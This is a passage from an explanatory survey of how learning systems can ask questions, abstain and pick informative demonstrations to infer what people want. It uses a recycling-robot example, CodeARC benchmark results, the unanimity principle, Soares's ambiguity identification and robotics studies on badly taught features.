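A poor prior can also make the method stop at the wrong program. Chan and Cotterell prove that this happens exactly when some other group has a higher prior probability and fits every answer. Suppose the robot uses the prior that favours short rules. It asks about the full tin and then the full pot, and both stay out. "Empty" now has a probability of 2/3 and "plastic and empty" 1/3, so the robot stops and adopts "empty". One more question, about an empty tin, would have corrected the mistake.

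### Results on CodeARC

Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions that Anjiang Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025. The learner sees one or ten starting examples and may ask for further outputs, up to 30 examples in total. They compared the method with an agent in which the same language model chose its own questions and decided when to stop. This agent could also submit two programs for checking before its final answer.

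The table gives the results with one starting example. "No questions" means returning a program from the most probable group at the outset.

| Model | Agent: correct (examples) | No questions: correct | Chosen questions: correct (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4% (19.0) | 14.6% | 16.7% (15.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% (16.6) | 17.9% | 21.2% (12.9) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.9% (19.6) | 16.8% | 23.0% (9.0) |
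| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0% (11.1) | 21.7% | 33.5% (10.8) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.3% (13.4) | 15.9% | 24.1% (5.9) |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9% (16.2) | 13.6% | 17.1% (13.5) |

With ten starting examples, Qwen2.5 32B gave the best result, 41.5%, and Olmo 3 gave the largest improvement over the agent, 22 percentage points. The agent did better only with Ministral.

Asking questions clearly helped, but the choice of questions mattered much less. Choosing test inputs at random required at most about one extra example per problem, and accuracy varied by no more than six percentage points across four selection methods.

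The bigger problem was the prior. Depending on the language model, 13% to 49% of runs never produced a program that fitted all the answers. Most of the other runs stopped early, and those that returned a program had seen only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the starting one. Of the runs that stopped because one group had more than half of the probability, 28% to 48% returned a correct program. With an accurate prior and exact calculations, this figure would have been above 50% for every model.

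The prior does not explain all of this gap, since 64 sampled programs may not include the correct one, and the final check searched for unusual inputs on which a program fails. Sampling more programs kept improving accuracy up to 256, the largest number tested. The models are also small, and a stronger one might propose better programs and judge them more accurately. Still, "more than half" was an unreliable signal to stop asking. The tests also assumed that every answer was correct, but real users may answer incorrectly.

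### Answering only when every rule agrees

The robot can act before it has settled on one rule. After the pot and the box, all four rules accept the eight kinds of empty plastic object, so the robot can put those in the bin and leave the other 24 kinds alone. Once it has seen the full pot left out of the bin, the two remaining rules agree on 24 kinds. After the empty tin, the robot can sort all 32 kinds.

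In 2016, Fereshte Khani, Martin Rinard and Percy Liang applied what they called the unanimity principle to a system that translated questions into formal queries. The system answered "don't know" unless every model that fitted the training data gave the same output. Infinitely many models could fit, but Khani, Rinard and Liang showed how to test for agreement by comparing only two.

If the hypothesis space contains the intended rule and the examples are correct, any answer that all the remaining hypotheses agree on must be right, as in the earlier case of the drum. This holds even if the new objects look nothing like the examples, whereas the bounds for random examples require both to come from the same distribution.

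This depends on the first "if". In the second household, where the intended rule was "plastic or empty", three examples left the robot with only the rule "plastic". With one rule left, there could be no disagreement, so the robot would never abstain, and it would be wrong about eight kinds of object.

A larger space makes that failure less likely, but the robot then answers less often. Suppose the space contains the rules that join two "and"-rules with "or", and the robot has seen the pot and the box go in while the empty tin and the full pot stay out. One surviving rule accepts only the pot and the box. For any unseen kind of object, another surviving rule is "plastic and empty, or exactly this kind of object". The rules therefore disagree about all 28 unseen kinds, so the robot abstains on all of them. A robot restricted to "and"-rules could sort everything after the same four examples.

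A designer can relax the requirement and let the robot act when hypotheses holding, say, 95% of the probability agree. The robot that kept all $2^{32}$ rules but favoured "and"-rules gave the large, full metal drum a 2.6% chance of belonging in the bin, so it would leave the drum out instead of abstaining. It would answer more often under this looser requirement, but its errors would stay near 5% only if its prior were well calibrated, and the CodeARC results are a reason not to assume that.

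### Asking about the wind

So far the robot has had a list of the five features that might matter. A person's examples also leave many other things untested, such as an object's colour, brand or which way it was facing. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) uses the term *ambiguity identification* for the task of noticing which untested dimensions matter.

Soares describes training a powerful system on real cases, with happy people rated highly and pointless suffering rated poorly. The simplest rule that fits might be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, including cheap animatronic figures. The programmers could easily forget to include such figures with a low rating, because it seems obvious that they don't count. Soares calls this kind of mistake an *unforeseen induction*. He therefore wants the system to find plausible dimensions that the training data do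 not cover and ask about them.

A system that asks its programmers to resolve ambiguities could ask about too many. Soares imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, so the programmers lose interest long before it asks whether brains are necessary.

Expected information gain alone does not solve this. Suppose the robot has 40 extra features that the examples never varied, and gives each an independent 50% chance of mattering. A question that changes any one of them gains one bit, so the robot has no reason to ask about colour before the direction the pot was facing. If the prior instead gives the pot's direction a 0.1% chance of mattering, a question about it gains only 0.011 bits in expectation and ranks last. The learner needs a bias about which features people care about, as well as one about rules.

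Information gain also ignores how harmful a mistake would be. Asking about a feature with a 1% chance of mattering yields 0.08 bits, whether the feature is the colour of the lid or the presence of a battery that could start a fire. A sensible robot would ask about the battery first.

Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from sparse data. He also points out that a system with a good enough model of its operators may already have enough information to infer that they care more about brains than about breezes. The difficulty is getting the system to use that information correctly.

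### Finding the features that people taught badly

Recent work in robotics tackles a smaller version of the problem, in which the robot has a list of candidate features. *Robots That Know What to Ask* starts from a model in which the person pays a different amount of attention to each feature:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the value of feature $i$ along the trajectory $\xi$, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how carefully they attended to it. As with a single $\beta$, the demonstrations determine only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at widely varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may be concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

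The robot decides how much variation suggests a badly taught feature by comparing the person's demonstrations with simulated ones in which someone either optimises the feature or ignores it. It then names the features that the person probably taught badly, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

In one simulation, a robot arm carried coffee across a table. Four features mattered, including distance from a laptop and from a person, and four did not, such as distance from a fork. GPT-5.2 judged each feature's relevance from a description of the task, and the robot ignored the ones the model judged irrelevant. With up to five further demonstrations, the method matched or beat asking about random features in every combination the researchers tried.

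They also ran a study with 12 people and a real arm. The quality of the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the badly taught feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. But the robot gave extra weight to the named feature only in the first case. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three, the differences were no longer significant. The robot also always named the correct feature, so the study did not test whether it could find that feature itself. The study did show that people often could not work out what the robot had failed to learn just by watching it.

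*Asking Smarter Questions* replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. The robot keeps its beliefs about well-taught features, discards those about badly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Most of its uncertainty then concerns the badly taught features, so choosing questions by information gain targets those features. In simulation, this raised the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard question selection.

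In a study with another 12 people, the revised beliefs and a sentence naming the badly taught feature each improved the result significantly after ten questions, and they worked best together. As before, the researchers told the robot which feature was badly taught. Naming the feature can make the result worse if the robot asks too many questions. In simulations with one badly taught feature, the learned reward peaked after a few questions and then got worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others.

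These systems avoid asking about the wind mainly because a language model classifies it as irrelevant. That is an advance on Soares's problem, since he had no comparable source of common sense in 2015. But the prompt in the coffee task instructed GPT-5.2 to reject any feature whose importance was unclear. This keeps the list of features short, but it could also remove the kind of feature Soares worried about, whose importance becomes clear only when something goes wrong.

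### Choosing where the person demonstrates

A robot can also learn more by changing the situation in which the person acts. If a corridor leads to only one room, watching someone walk down it does not reveal which room they prefer. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose environments from a fixed set and request a demonstration in each.

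Their method first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where a new demonstration would add the most information relative to what the learner already has. If the reward had a single unknown weight, this would mean comparing those two amounts directly. With many weights, the method compares them on the combination of weights for which an environment offers the largest relative gain.

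After $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations each, and under conditions on $n$ and $m$, the loss from using the learned reward in a new environment $P$ is at most about

$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm} + g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2,$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The number $d_U$ counts the independent combinations of weights that the available environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a similar number that allows for noise. $B_\theta$ limits the size of the weights. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the second does not. It depends on $g_\perp(P)$, which measures how far good behaviour in $P$ depends on combinations that none of the available environments reveal.

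Villin and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts in sets of 100 small mazes, each with three possible goals. With 20 demonstrations, a version that skipped the initial cycle did as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The full method, which alone has the guarantee, caught up with this version after about 60 demonstrations. Both versions often chose mazes in which the goals were out of reach. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary square is better than another.

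Choosing environments made little difference when the environments were all alike. When they differed greatly, the version without the cycle lost about a third less reward in the worst of 1,000 new environments than taking them in turn did.

The second term in the bound gives a partial answer to Soares. Before anyone demonstrates anything, the learner can calculate which combinations of weights its environments cannot reveal. If the household never has any large rubbish, for example, the robot can tell that no demonstration there will show whether size matters. This works only for features on the learner's list, and it does not show which gaps are important. The theory also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is noisily rational with a known $\beta$, though an extension allows for some error in the model of the expert.

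### What each choice costs

Suppose the robot is holding the full pot and still assigns equal probability to all four rules. Wrongly putting a full pot in the recycling incurs a loss of 20 because it can spoil the load, while throwing away something recyclable incurs a loss of only 1. The loss to the person is 2 for answering a question and 1 for sorting an object that the robot has left. The table gives expected losses.

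| Choice | One full pot | Ten full pots | One object where either mistake costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put it in the recycling | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Keep it out | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Leave it for the person | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Ask once | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For a single pot, the cautious action of keeping it out is best because the mistake it risks is minor. Asking is better if the robot expects more than four such pots, since one answer covers them all. Leaving the object for the person is best when objects of that kind are rare and either mistake would be serious.

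Real questions vary in the effort they require. *Asking Smarter Questions* compared the workload of its participants with that of people who had given further demonstrations in the earlier study. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for choosing between trajectories and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for choosing and 24.2 for guiding, but the difference was not significant. Choosing is much less physically demanding, but the evidence does not show that it takes less thought. Finding good questions also takes computation. Chan and Cotterell's method called the language model 32 to 78 times per problem, compared with five to ten times for the agent.

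A less obvious drawback of caution is that the robot may learn nothing from it. If the robot puts everything doubtful in the general waste, the person may never look there and notice the empty tins. Leaving the doubtful objects out shows the person that the robot is unsure, and the robot can learn where they belong by watching where the person puts them. Caution also requires knowing which mistake is worse, which again depends on what the person wants.

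None of these choices protects a robot that is certain of a wrong rule. In the second household, the robot with only "plastic" left would expect no benefit from asking, abstaining or being careful. The remedy is to ask occasionally about objects on which all the remaining rules agree.
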